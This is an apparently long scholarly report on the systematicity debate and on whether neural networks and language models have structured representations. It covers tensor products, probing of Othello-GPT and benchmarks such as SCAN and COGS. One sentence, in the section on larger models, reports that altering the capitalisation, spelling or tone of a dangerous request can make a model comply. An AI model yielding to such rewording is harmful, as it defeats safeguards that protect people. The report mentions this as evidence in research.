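A better objection is that any table of numbers is the sum of other tables in indefinitely many ways, so it is unclear why one division should count as its real structure. The table for "John loves Mary", for example, is also the sum of pairs of tables that have nothing to do with John or Mary. The answer has to come from the rest of the system. If later operations treat the table as two names bound to two roles, and produce the right results for every combination, then this division, unlike the others, explains what the system does.

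According to Aydede, Smolensky and van Gelder thought that research on such networks left no reason in principle to accept Fodor and McLaughlin's claim, even if no existing model could yet explain the systematicity of inference. Chalmers went further and presented his experiment as a direct counterexample. He conceded that a network that decoded a vector and then worked on the parts would really be a symbol system, but his second network transformed one code directly into another.

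The scores alone don't quite establish this, because the second network had a hidden layer of 13 nodes where it could have recovered the names before combining them again. To rule this out, researchers would have to examine that layer with probes and interventions. The tensor product example refutes the claim that structure-sensitive processing requires the parts to be present, because it shows that a system need not unpack its representations. It doesn't show whether a particular trained network unpacks them.

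### A symbol the network had not seen

Robert Hadley objected that the networks of this period had not shown what he called strong systematicity, the ability to handle a familiar word in a position where it had never appeared during training. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, tried to answer this objection and a harder one. They trained a network on a rule of logic that turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B" and back. A could be p, q, r or s, and B could be one of these symbols or a simple compound such as "if p then q".

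There are 288 inferences of this kind. The researchers trained the network on the 126 that do not contain s and tested it on the 162 that do. It got all 162 right in each of five runs from different random starting weights. In a second experiment, the training examples included s but never to the left of a connective such as "or". The network again got the full set right in all five runs, which meets Hadley's standard.

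The network had some information about s in the first experiment. A separate network generated the vectors for all the symbols and put s in the same class as p, q and r, so its vector resembled theirs. Niklasson and van Gelder argue that this is fair, because nobody could use the new word "zork" correctly without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb. They found that a smaller version of the network arranged its formulas in an orderly way, with those containing s lying between the ones it had been trained on. This suggests that the network succeeded because the new symbol fell inside a region it had learned to process. A classical rule, by contrast, would apply to any symbol of the right type, however unusual its physical form.

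They described their model as much too crude to represent real human capacities, and had not tested it on sentences more deeply nested than those in training. Even so, they thought it settled what such networks can do in principle. Phillips (1994) was more sceptical, arguing in *Connectionism and Systematicity* that standard feedforward and recurrent networks, as researchers were then using them, could not demonstrate strong systematicity.

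### Possible systems and necessary ones

Fodor and McLaughlin also repeated an objection from the 1988 paper, that connectionists have to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network can be. No experiment of this kind could answer that objection. In a passage Chalmers quotes, Fodor and McLaughlin complain that an engineer could as easily wire a network to link aRb with "the last of the Mohicans" as with bRa.

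Chalmers calls this a red herring. A human brain would not be systematic either if its neurons were connected differently, and nobody concludes that human thought is unsystematic. He thinks the relevant question is what happens when a normal brain develops in different surroundings. Connectionists would need to find a property that makes a network systematic and then explain why ordinary development produces networks with that property. He admits they had made progress only on the first.

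Chalmers is right that Fodor and McLaughlin's standard is too strict, and the classical theory does not meet it either, since a grammar can have arbitrary gaps. But they were right to ask why we never find minds with such gaps, and some networks explain this better than others. A system that can form the tensor product of any filler with any role has no gaps unless someone adds them, so the explanation lies mainly in how the system combines its vectors. The design of a RAAM does not rule out gaps. It might learn to encode "John loves Michael" and fail on "Michael loves John", and its limited success with sentences outside its training sample shows that this is a real possibility. An explanation based on a RAAM therefore depends heavily on its training.

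### Are such systems classical after all?

Aydede would still count such systems as classical if their operations depend on their recoverable parts. He points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 definition doesn't require the parts to be physically present, and he says the arguments from productivity and systematicity don't require this either.

Aydede's positive argument starts from the fact that logicians can define a formal system without choosing a notation. The definition might require that every two sentences have a conjunction, that different pairs have different conjunctions, and that a mechanical procedure can recover the two sentences from their conjunction. Writing "P & Q" meets these conditions, and so does Gödel numbering. A RAAM would too if it kept its codes distinct and could decode them reliably, although Aydede does not assume that real RAAMs can do this for long sentences.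 Since all three would satisfy the definition, he sees no reason to say that only the first has real syntactic structure.

Defenders of classical theories have their own reasons to welcome this conclusion. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but holds that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

Much of this disagreement is verbal. Van Gelder and Aydede can agree on every fact about a network, including that the parts are recoverable but not present and that later operations respond to the structure, yet disagree about whether to call it classical. It is classical under the broader definition of 1988 but not under the one Fodor and McLaughlin gave in 1990, under which it has what this report calls non-classical structure.

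Even the presence of the parts can depend on a choice of little importance. In the first version of the example, where the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns of the table for "John loves Mary" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vectors for John and Mary. The parts are literally there, side by side, as they would be in two memory locations. Now rotate the two roles, so that lover is (0.6, 0.8) and beloved is (−0.8, 0.6). These vectors are still perpendicular, so the network can still read out both names without interference. But the table becomes:

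```
  0.6  0.8
 −0.8  0.6
```

Neither column is now the vector for a name, but the table still carries the same information. Any network that could use the first version could use the second after a suitable change to the weights applied to it. It would be strange if a theory of the mind were true of one version and false of the other.

Other parts of the dispute are empirical. One is whether a network unpacks its representations before using them, which affects the steps it takes and where it can go wrong. The theories may also predict different mistakes. If a network has overlapping roles and reads out the lover without using the dual vector, the result contains some of the beloved's vector, and noise could change the answer from John to Mary. Such mistakes should be more common when the two roles have similar vectors and when the network holds many bindings at once. A system that stores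 each name in its own memory location can also make mistakes, but it would need a further assumption to explain why similar roles should cause more of them.

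## When the state of a language model represents something

In a tensor product system, the table of numbers for "John loves Mary" has its meaning because the designer decided which vectors stand for John and Mary. Nobody makes that decision for a trained language model, so we need to know whether its activation vectors represent anything before asking whether they have constituents.

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation vector a representation, and in that sense a language model's states trivially represent something. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes William Ramsey's complaint that this habit replaces the representational theory of mind with a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". The claim that a state represents something is interesting only if the state has to meet stricter conditions.

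### Information, use and error

A state that represents a feature must carry information about it. Smoke carries information about fire because someone who sees smoke has less reason to be unsure whether there is a fire. For a network, the measure is mutual information, the amount by which the vector reduces uncertainty about the feature:

I(feature; vector) = H(feature) − H(feature | vector)

Entropy, written H, is a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half the sentences in a collection have singular subjects and half have plural ones. The uncertainty about a subject's grammatical number is then 1 bit. If a probe predicts the number from the activation vector with 90% accuracy for both kinds of subject, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The vector therefore carries at least 0.53 bits of information about number, and a better probe might extract more.

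Carrying information about something is too common to be enough for representing it. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but does not represent the ink. For a state to represent something, the system must also use the information the state carries. Someone who uses the map to find her way relies on what it shows about the streets. If she only ever used it to soak up spilled milk, its information about the streets would make no difference to what she did.

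Finally, a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually occurs when a fly passes but sometimes when a bee does. If the state meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Most naturalistic theories avoid this by appealing to function. On these theories, a state represents what it is supposed to respond to, which depends on a history of selection. According to Millière and Buckner, training can play the same role for a neural network as evolution does for the frog, because it keeps internal states that help the network succeed at its task.

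### Testing for grammatical number

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turned the three conditions into experimental tests. One example is the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us". BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave", and we might suppose it does so because it represents the subject as singular.

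Researchers test for information by probing the model's vectors for the subject's grammatical number, and test for use by altering the vector so that it carries less information about number. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read number, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain. In practice, this means checking several probes.

The model should then stop distinguishing singular from plural verbs. If it gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the change, it should now give them about 50% each. If it switched to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", it would still be distinguishing singular from plural, and the experiment would have disturbed tense. The change should also leave other information intact. If the change scrambled the model's record of which noun goes with which verb, the model would choose the wrong verb form even if the altered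 information about number had no effect on its choice. Harding suggests training more probes for such properties and checking that their readings stay roughly the same.

To test for error, researchers start with a sentence that the model gets wrong. If the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, they check whether the probe classifies the vector as plural. They then shift the vector towards the singular without changing anything else. If the model now produces the singular verb, it probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject's number. Swapping in a vector from a different sentence would not be enough, because this assumes that the other vector is correct.

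An earlier experiment, reported in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), comes close to carrying out the whole procedure. It studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and updates a running memory. It used sentences such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests…", where several words separate the subject from its verb. In many of the sentences, one of those words was a noun of the opposite number to the subject, which tends to cause the network to make errors.

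Probes of the memory in the network's second layer identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 91% accuracy when the network went on to rate the right verb as more likely, but only 65% when it rated the wrong one as more likely. In the sentences the network got wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after the misleading noun. A probe with no information should be right about half the time, so accuracy below chance means the probes tended to read the opposite number. We would expect this if the memory misrepresented the subject, though Giulianelli and colleagues describe it as a loss of information.

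The researchers also found signs of error as early as the subject. They therefore used the probes to adjust the network's state just after it had read the subject, and report that this made the network much more accurate on the verb. This is good evidence that all three conditions are met, though Harding regards the method as only an approximation to her test. The method relies on a single probe for each state, and the adjustment could also change other information.

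Yetman accepts versions of the first two conditions but drops the third. He argues that accurate representations do not always explain success, and that inaccurate ones do not always explain failure. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost, and a driver whose map is accurate only for the highways will do well if she stays on them. Both points are correct, but Harding's third condition requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The second driver's map misrepresents the other streets even if she never finds out. The third condition should stay because we could not say that either map was accurate without some standard of correctness.

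Harding stipulates the task, and the task determines what counts as an error, so her tests do not supply that standard. Her stipulation is uncontroversial for grammatical number, because a network trained to predict English text does better if it tracks whether the subject is singular or plural.

### A network that plays Othello

Grammatical number is a property of the text itself. The best-known test of whether a network can represent something its input does not describe uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour.

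*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next move from sequences of moves such as "A4, E6, B3". The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board. Yetman reports that up to 99.99% of the model's moves were legal. When the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal.

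The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did this accurately, but linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that linear probes succeed when each disc is labelled as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The earlier linear probes did badly because the model encodes discs this way rather than by colour.

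The labels matter because a linear probe, which relies on a weighted sum, can find "mine" easily and still fail to find "black". If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's is −1, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the black discs from the white ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reached the same result about relative labels, even for a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

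Researchers tested whether the model uses this information by changing the activations that represent a square. Suppose C4 is empty, D4 holds one of the opponent's discs and E4 holds one of the player's own. C4 is a legal move because a disc there would trap the disc on D4. If the researchers add a vector to the activations that changes D4 from "yours" to "mine", a disc on C4 would no longer trap anything in that row, so the model should stop predicting C4 unless it is legal for another reason. When researchers made changes of this kind, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

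The altered state in these experiments also misrepresents the game, because the actual sequence of moves still puts the opponent's disc on D4, and the model predicts moves that would suit a different board. Training rewarded the model for predicting legal moves, which gives the state the function of tracking the actual board. A closer match to Harding's third test would be to take the few illegal moves that the model makes without intervention, look for a square that it has recorded wrongly, and correct that square.

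The model does not always rely on the board state to choose a move. Late in a game, nearly every empty square is a legal move, and Yetman notes that the model often selects its next move in an earlier layer than the one where it computes the board state.

Millière and Buckner describe work published in 2024 that found Othello-GPT has no single, consistent procedure for working out the board. It uses a "bag of heuristics", combining the results of many local rules that sometimes conflict. For example, one rule might be that if someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then the disc on B4 has probably flipped. This counts against the idea that the model has grasped the rules of Othello as a whole. It is less of a problem for the claim that the model represents individual squares, because local rules can together produce a state that tracks the contents of a square such as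 D4 and that later layers use.

More recent assessments have mostly upheld that narrower claim. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that updates its record of a changing situation. Millière and Buckner (2026) think it has a world model in a minimal sense, because relations among its internal states mirror relations on the board and its success depends on this match. They find no evidence that it tries out future moves, as a human player would, and they leave open whether a fuller world model would require this.

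### Representations or memorised answers?

Some critics suspect that language models succeed by memorising. In the extreme case, a model would be a look-up table, a list that pairs each input with an output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives the answer to 7 × 8 without calculation, but it has no answer to 13 × 12. Yetman argues that language models sometimes rely on memorised pairs, but that representations best explain the cases where they do not.

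One of his examples is the version of Othello-GPT whose training data excluded a quarter of the possible games. The other is a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, such as (255, 165, 0) for orange, all from one part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random.

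The model might have seen the real pairs during training, so Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole system. Every name had a new code, but the colours kept their distances and directions from one another. The model did just as well, at 36%. It could not have memorised the new pairs, and Yetman concludes that it had learned how colours are related and used those relations to place new ones.

A critic might reply that a more flexible table could also handle new inputs. Yetman imagines a translation program that sorts English words by letter pairs. It has never seen "kitty", but the word shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program translates it as *chaton*. He replies that the program's categories are learned representations of the input. This answers the objection but weakens his conclusion, because a system could then have representations while containing no information about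 kittens except the word's spelling.

Yetman also admits that behaviour alone cannot show how a system works. He imagines a driver who collects her children from school by an unfamiliar route. She may have used a map, tried every road, or happened to live in a town where turning right at each junction leads to the school. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, makes a similar point with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. When a child passes a psychological test, we can assume that her brain works much like an adult's. Grzankowski argues that we have no such background knowledge about language models, so we have to look inside them.

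The colour experiment is therefore suggestive, but the evidence from Othello-GPT is stronger because it includes interventions. Yetman also cites a 2024 study of a full-sized language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers found a pattern of activation corresponding to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the pattern at ten times its original strength, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it otherwise would not have, and even described itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes in a way that fits the pattern's apparent content. But a tenfold increase is large, and smaller changes would provide better evidence of what the pattern normally does.

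This evidence supports Yetman's modest conclusion that representations drive some of the behaviour of language models. He takes no position on whether those representations are of the world or only of text.

### Can the content reach beyond text?

Whether the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge represents a bridge, or only the words people use to write about one, depends on the theory of content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing something is just carrying information about it, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. What people write about the bridge depends partly on what the bridge is like, so a state that carries information about their words can also carry some about the bridge.

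On theories that appeal to function, a state that carries information about something represents it only if training selected the state because it tracks the world. Butlin (2021), whom Millière and Buckner cite, sees a difficulty here. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose many people write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that predicts the same words in similar contexts is doing what its training rewarded, so it is hard to see how it has made a mistake about the wall.

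Mollo and Millière (2025) reply that developers also train models on human preferences, and people prefer factually accurate answers. They argue that this further training selects internal states for their contribution to true answers, which gives those states the function of representing the world. A state that leads the model to repeat the myth about the wall therefore fails to perform that function. On this view, cameras and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world, because whether it does depends on what its training selects for.

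The argument is based on the right kind of training, but human preferences are an imperfect guide to truth. If the people rating the answers believed the myth, they would reward the model for repeating it, and a critic could say that the function of its states is to track what raters approve of. The case is stronger when developers can check an answer without relying on opinion, such as by running a program the model wrote.

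If what a model represents depends partly on its training history, two models with identical weights, and so identical behavior, could represent different things because only one had been rewarded for accuracy. No probe or intervention could distinguish them. On this theory, experiments on a finished model can show which information it uses, but they can't settle whether its states are about the world, because that also depends on how developers trained it.

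Titus (2024) objects more generally that the statistical properties of text explain the behavior of language models better than meaning does. This is a fair challenge to anyone who attributes content to a model because its answers are fluent. But both explanations can be true. The frog's brain also responds to statistical regularities in the light that reaches its eyes, and its state can still represent flies if it has the function of detecting them. An appeal to content is useful if it predicts something we would not expect from the statistics alone, such as the effect of correcting one particular state.

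Internal states can also represent things beyond text through structural correspondence, in which relations among the states match relations among the things they represent. On a map, for example, the distances between dots match the distances between towns, to scale. Accidental matches are easy to find. The heights of three books on a shelf might be in the same proportions as the distances from London to three other cities, but the books do not represent the cities. Philosophers who defend this approach, such as Nicholas Shea, therefore require that the system's success depend on using the correspondence.

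Othello-GPT meets this requirement for a small, artificial world with fixed rules. Whether ordinary language models exploit correspondences with the real world is more controversial, and Millière and Buckner cite both Mollo and Millière, and Williams (2025), on the question. A good test would be to find a model whose vectors for cities are arranged like the cities themselves, shift one city's vector to the east, and ask the model how far that city is from several others. If all the answers changed by the right amounts, the model would be using the arrangement. If only a few did, it would more likely have stored the distances separately.

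### What the evidence establishes before any question of structure

Some neural networks trained to predict sequences have internal states that represent features of their input, such as grammatical number. Othello-GPT also has states that represent the board position, which its input never describes. These states carry information that later processing uses, and training provides a standard by which they can be wrong. It is much less certain that the states of ordinary language models represent the world beyond text. Whether they do depends partly on what further experiments would show and partly on which theory of content is correct.

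None of this requires the state to have constituents. A state that records whether a subject is singular or plural could be a single number. The success of linear probes on Othello-GPT does not show that its record of the board is structured either. In a structured representation, the same filler would recur in different roles. Each square resembles a role, and "mine", "yours" and "empty" resemble the fillers. But the probes have a separate set of weights for each of the 64 × 3 = 192 combinations of square and label, so they would work equally well if "mine at D4" had no more in common with "mine at C4" than with "empty at H8".

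## Do neural networks generalise systematically?

If a network's state for "John loves Mary" has nothing in common with its state for "Mary loves John", training it on one sentence should not help it with the other. Researchers can therefore look for signs of shared structure from the network's behaviour alone. They leave some combinations of familiar words out of the training data, then test the network on them.

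The difficulty of a systematicity test depends on what researchers leave out of the training data. Connectionists in the 1990s tried to meet Robert Hadley's standard of strong systematicity, but Hadley also defined a weaker kind. Suppose a network learns from "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", and must then process "Mary loves John". The sentence is new, but the network has already seen Mary as a lover and John as a beloved, so it needs only weak systematicity. It would need strong systematicity if John had never been the beloved in training. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, apply Hadley's levels to current tests and find that many require only the weaker kinds.

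### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, tests whether a network can translate commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. The easiest version of the test divides the commands at random into a training set and a test set. This version is easier than it sounds. Vegner and colleagues report that even with 98% of the training set removed, each test command without an "and" appeared in training about eight times on average.

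In a harder version, the training data includes complex commands with other verbs, but "jump" appears only on its own. The network must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, report that a standard transformer made no mistakes in the random version but got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong. A good score on SCAN would have proved little, though, because other researchers showed in 2018 that a network can do well on it with simple modelling tricks that require no structured representations.

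COGS, published by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in 2020, uses English sentences. The network has to translate each sentence into a formula that gives its meaning. "A balloon was drawn by Emma" becomes, roughly:

balloon(x₁) and draw.theme(x₃, x₁) and draw.agent(x₃, Emma)

Here x₁ is the balloon, x₃ is the act of drawing, the theme is what someone drew, and the agent is who drew it.

Most test sentences in COGS put words into new positions within familiar structures. For example, a noun that was always a subject in training might now be an object. Other test sentences have structures that never occurred in training. In training, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but in the test sentence "The cake on the table burned", such a phrase describes the subject. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers are nearly perfect when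 words take new positions in familiar structures and fail almost completely with new structures. The "jump" results show that a standard transformer can fail even with a familiar structure if it has seen one of the words only in isolation.

Some of the failures on new structures came from the notation. COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word, counting from zero, so "balloon" is x₁ and "drawn" is x₃. In training, a noun with a phrase attached always comes after the verb and tends to have a high number. In "The cake on the table burned", such a noun comes near the start, so the network has to produce a combination of number and role that it has rarely or never produced before. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released ReCOGS, which breaks such correlations and removes irrelevant symbols without changing what any formula means. The same types of network did much better on its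 new structures. A low score on COGS is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot combine words in new ways, since the notation alone may have caused the errors.

### Learning a language from a few examples

Lake and Baroni's 2023 study compared a network directly with people. Both had to learn a tiny invented language in which words stand for coloured discs or for ways of arranging them. One version of the language is:

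| Words | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| zup | YELLOW |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |

A learner can work out that "fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, that "blicket" puts the preceding colour on both sides of the following one, and that "kiki" swaps everything before it with everything after it. In the examples, "zup" appears only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN, but the test combines it with the other words.

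A query might be "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep". Further examples show that "kiki" applies last, so the learner first works out each side. "Zup blicket wif" is YELLOW GREEN YELLOW, and "dax fep" is RED RED RED. The learner then swaps them to get RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and answered 10 queries. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when it was longer than any in the examples. Their mistakes followed patterns, and in about a quarter of them people gave one disc for each word, as if "fep" were another colour. Before this study, the debate had relied mainly on thought experiments about what people can do.

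The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, tiny by the standards of a language model. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In each episode, the network received the examples and a query together as one long input and had to produce the discs. "Dax" might be red in one episode and blue in the next, so the network had to find the word's meaning in the examples rather than store it in its weights. This is called meta-learning, because it trains a network to learn new languages instead of mastering one. Lake and Baroni kept the test language out of training and did not change the weights during the test. To get the network to make human mistakes, they also mixed such mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them.

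In the most systematic of ten training runs, the network got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers from the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right, close to the human figure, and 77.8% were right for longer sequences. The network's mistakes were less like people's, since 56.3% of them gave one disc for each word.

The network's training included human-like mistakes at human-like rates, which makes its close match to people's accuracy less impressive. Lake and Baroni also built a symbolic model that applied the correct rules but sometimes made the mistakes people make, and it predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The network clearly beat the symbolic model only in a separate task, where people had to guess what words meant without seeing any examples. That task measures how people tend to guess, and has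 little to do with whether they can recombine what they know.

Meta-learning also helped with the older tests. Lake and Baroni cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" commands from 99.27% to 0.22% by changing what the words meant from one episode to the next. On COGS, the error rate for new words in familiar structures fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got every item wrong when SCAN required longer sequences or COGS required new structures. Lake and Baroni accept that the method works only when a new task is of the same general kind as those the network has practised. They still claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by showing that a neural network can be as systematic as people.

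### Changing details that should make no difference

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They examined whether it applies the rules of one language consistently, whether it ignores the arbitrary pairing of words with colours, and whether it can learn languages with slightly different rules.

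At the first level, they kept Lake and Baroni's examples, generated 100 new queries, and tested each query with every pairing of words and colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly with every pairing, 24 with only some pairings, and 25 with none.

Goodale and Mascarenhas looked closely at one query, which in the language above would be "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The network gave the correct answer, YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED, in 46% of cases. Some of its other answers make sense if "blicket" applies after "kiki", although the examples suggest otherwise. Counting those as correct raises the figure to 70%. Yet the network handled "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs by one word. They compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but is stumped by "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

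The two queries are not equally hard, however. The network answered Lake and Baroni's query correctly with six yellow discs, but it would have given the same answer if it had exchanged the wrong parts or none at all. Its success therefore does not show that it put the parts in the right order. This helps to explain the difference in scores, but it also weakens Lake and Baroni's evidence.

The second level concerns choices that have no bearing on the rules, such as which colour the examples show only on its own. For the "dax blicket zup" query, accuracy depended heavily on that colour. Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might be to blame, so they also tested the network with the examples shuffled:

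| Colour shown only on its own | Correct, fixed order | Correct, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62% | 73% |
| Blue | 56% | 60% |
| Red | 54% | 76% |
| Purple | 50% | 69% |
| Pink | 38% | 67% |
| Yellow | 16% | 41% |
| Average | 46% | 64% |

Shuffling the examples helped, but the differences between colours remained. The improvement is a sign of fragility, because the order should not matter either.

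At the third level, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "fep" so that it repeated a colour a different number of times. The network could learn rules for two to eight repetitions, with accuracy falling as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, and with those rules it also failed to copy an answer that was already in its examples. During training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs, so these failures fit the limits that Lake and Baroni had acknowledged.

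Goodale and Mascarenhas found a failure within the range of output lengths used in training, which is harder to excuse. They trained a new network on rules that produced shorter and longer outputs, but none that produced four discs. The network could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. A system that had learned to count repetitions and apply the count to any colour should have no special trouble with four.

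Nobody tested people on these new queries, and people made many mistakes in the original experiment. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that people might do no better, though they doubt it. Their doubt seems justified for colours and for the missing number. It would be strange if people made mistakes mainly when the new colour was yellow, though they might well make mistakes on a six-word query.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, raise the possibility that the network had memorised patterns of rules. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to check the network's progress. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of these combined their rules in the same way as at least one of the 100,000 training languages. The network might therefore succeed by recognising a familiar pattern and filling in the new words and colours. This is a useful ability, and part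 of what a classical rule does, but it falls short of working out new rules.

Woydt and colleagues put each query to the network ten times and found that its accuracy on the worst three of these languages was 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst one, a word meaning "twice" appeared in only one example, where it combined with a word meaning "thrice" to turn one disc into six. Other examples showed that "thrice" turns one disc into three, so "twice" must double the number, but the network often treated "twice" as if it meant "thrice". Woydt and colleagues appear to have tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained to make human-like mistakes, which would explain some of the errors but hardly an accuracy of 41%.

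They also distinguish two kinds of error. A learner who always groups the words in an unintended way is wrong but may still be following a rule. Answers that change for no apparent reason are stronger evidence that the learner has no rule. The effect of colour is an error of this second, more serious kind.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Such tests are much harder to run on widely used language models, because outside researchers rarely know which combinations of words the training data included. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves.

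An invented language partly avoids this problem. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 scored only 58% on the disc task in Lake and Baroni's supplementary experiments. They take this as evidence that broad training on text does not produce the required ability. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced it, so its score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

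*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture. It cites an analysis of GPT-2, an early language model, in which about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in the training data shared. The sentences were usually grammatical, so the novelty did not come mainly from mistakes. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, which is unlikely to have been in their training data. But the paper also reports that changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can make a model comply with it, and describes this behaviour as "more piecemeal than systematic".

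Changing the training can help larger models too. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested two fairly small language models, Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B, on predicting the output of computer programs. Both improved significantly after the researchers changed the mix of examples in a final stage of training. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a much simpler network trained on many related tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like human learners, it did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed up. In both cases, a network's failure to combine things in new ways was at least partly a result of its training, and did not show a fixed limit on what such networks can learn.

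Another difficulty is that tests such as SCAN state the solution in the question. A network that reads "jump twice" has to interpret the instruction, not decide what to do. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) gave networks a harder problem, TranSGrid, in which the network is shown two six-by-six boards of digits and has to find a series of moves that turns one into the other. A move might shift a row, swap two columns or rotate a small block. Moves can overlap and partly undo one another, so the network can't treat them as independent steps.

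Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch, each on 30 million examples. The largest, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6% of new problems generated in the same way as the training examples. It solved 55.3% of problems designed to include more interactions between moves, and 15.8% of the hardest third. Many of the hardest problems had longer solutions than any in training, but the gap also appeared at solution lengths that were in the training data. When Qi and colleagues rearranged the problems so that most moves affected separate parts of the board, the score rose to 78.4%. When they supplied every move except the last, it rose only to 65.3%, or 78.4% with eight attempts.

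These results show that a network can learn a set of moves, combine them successfully in ordinary cases and still do badly when their effects interact. They are weaker evidence about systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because a system can fail to find a solution that it is able to represent. A person can understand every move in chess, and every sequence of moves, without being able to find a checkmate in five.

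### What behaviour can show

Griffiths and colleagues draw a conclusion about human minds from the successes of neural networks. The best evidence that people think with symbols has been how they behave: they combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Now neural networks do similar things. The evidential force of a behaviour depends on a ratio:

P(behaviour | symbols) / P(behaviour | no symbols)

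If systematic behaviour would be very unlikely without symbols, observing it strongly supports symbols. Griffiths and colleagues in effect argue that neural networks have raised the probability of such behaviour without symbols. They accept that symbolic theories can still describe the problems that minds solve, but argue that anyone who thinks the mind solves those problems by manipulating symbols now needs new evidence. They do not claim that networks match people in every respect.

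The argument depends on whether the successful networks lack symbols. If a network behaves systematically because training has produced a symbol system in it, it is not an example of systematic behaviour without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this and call for research on how networks produce their behaviour. Until that research is done, they should conclude that systematic behaviour is weaker evidence for symbols than it once seemed, though how much weaker is still unknown.

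Goodale and Mascarenhas object that systematicity has always involved more than behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why no mind can represent aRb but not bRa. A network that answered every query correctly would not provide one unless someone could say why networks of its kind have no such gaps. Goodale and Mascarenhas complain that Lake and Baroni never explain how meta-learning guarantees systematic behaviour, or why such behaviour emerges when it does.

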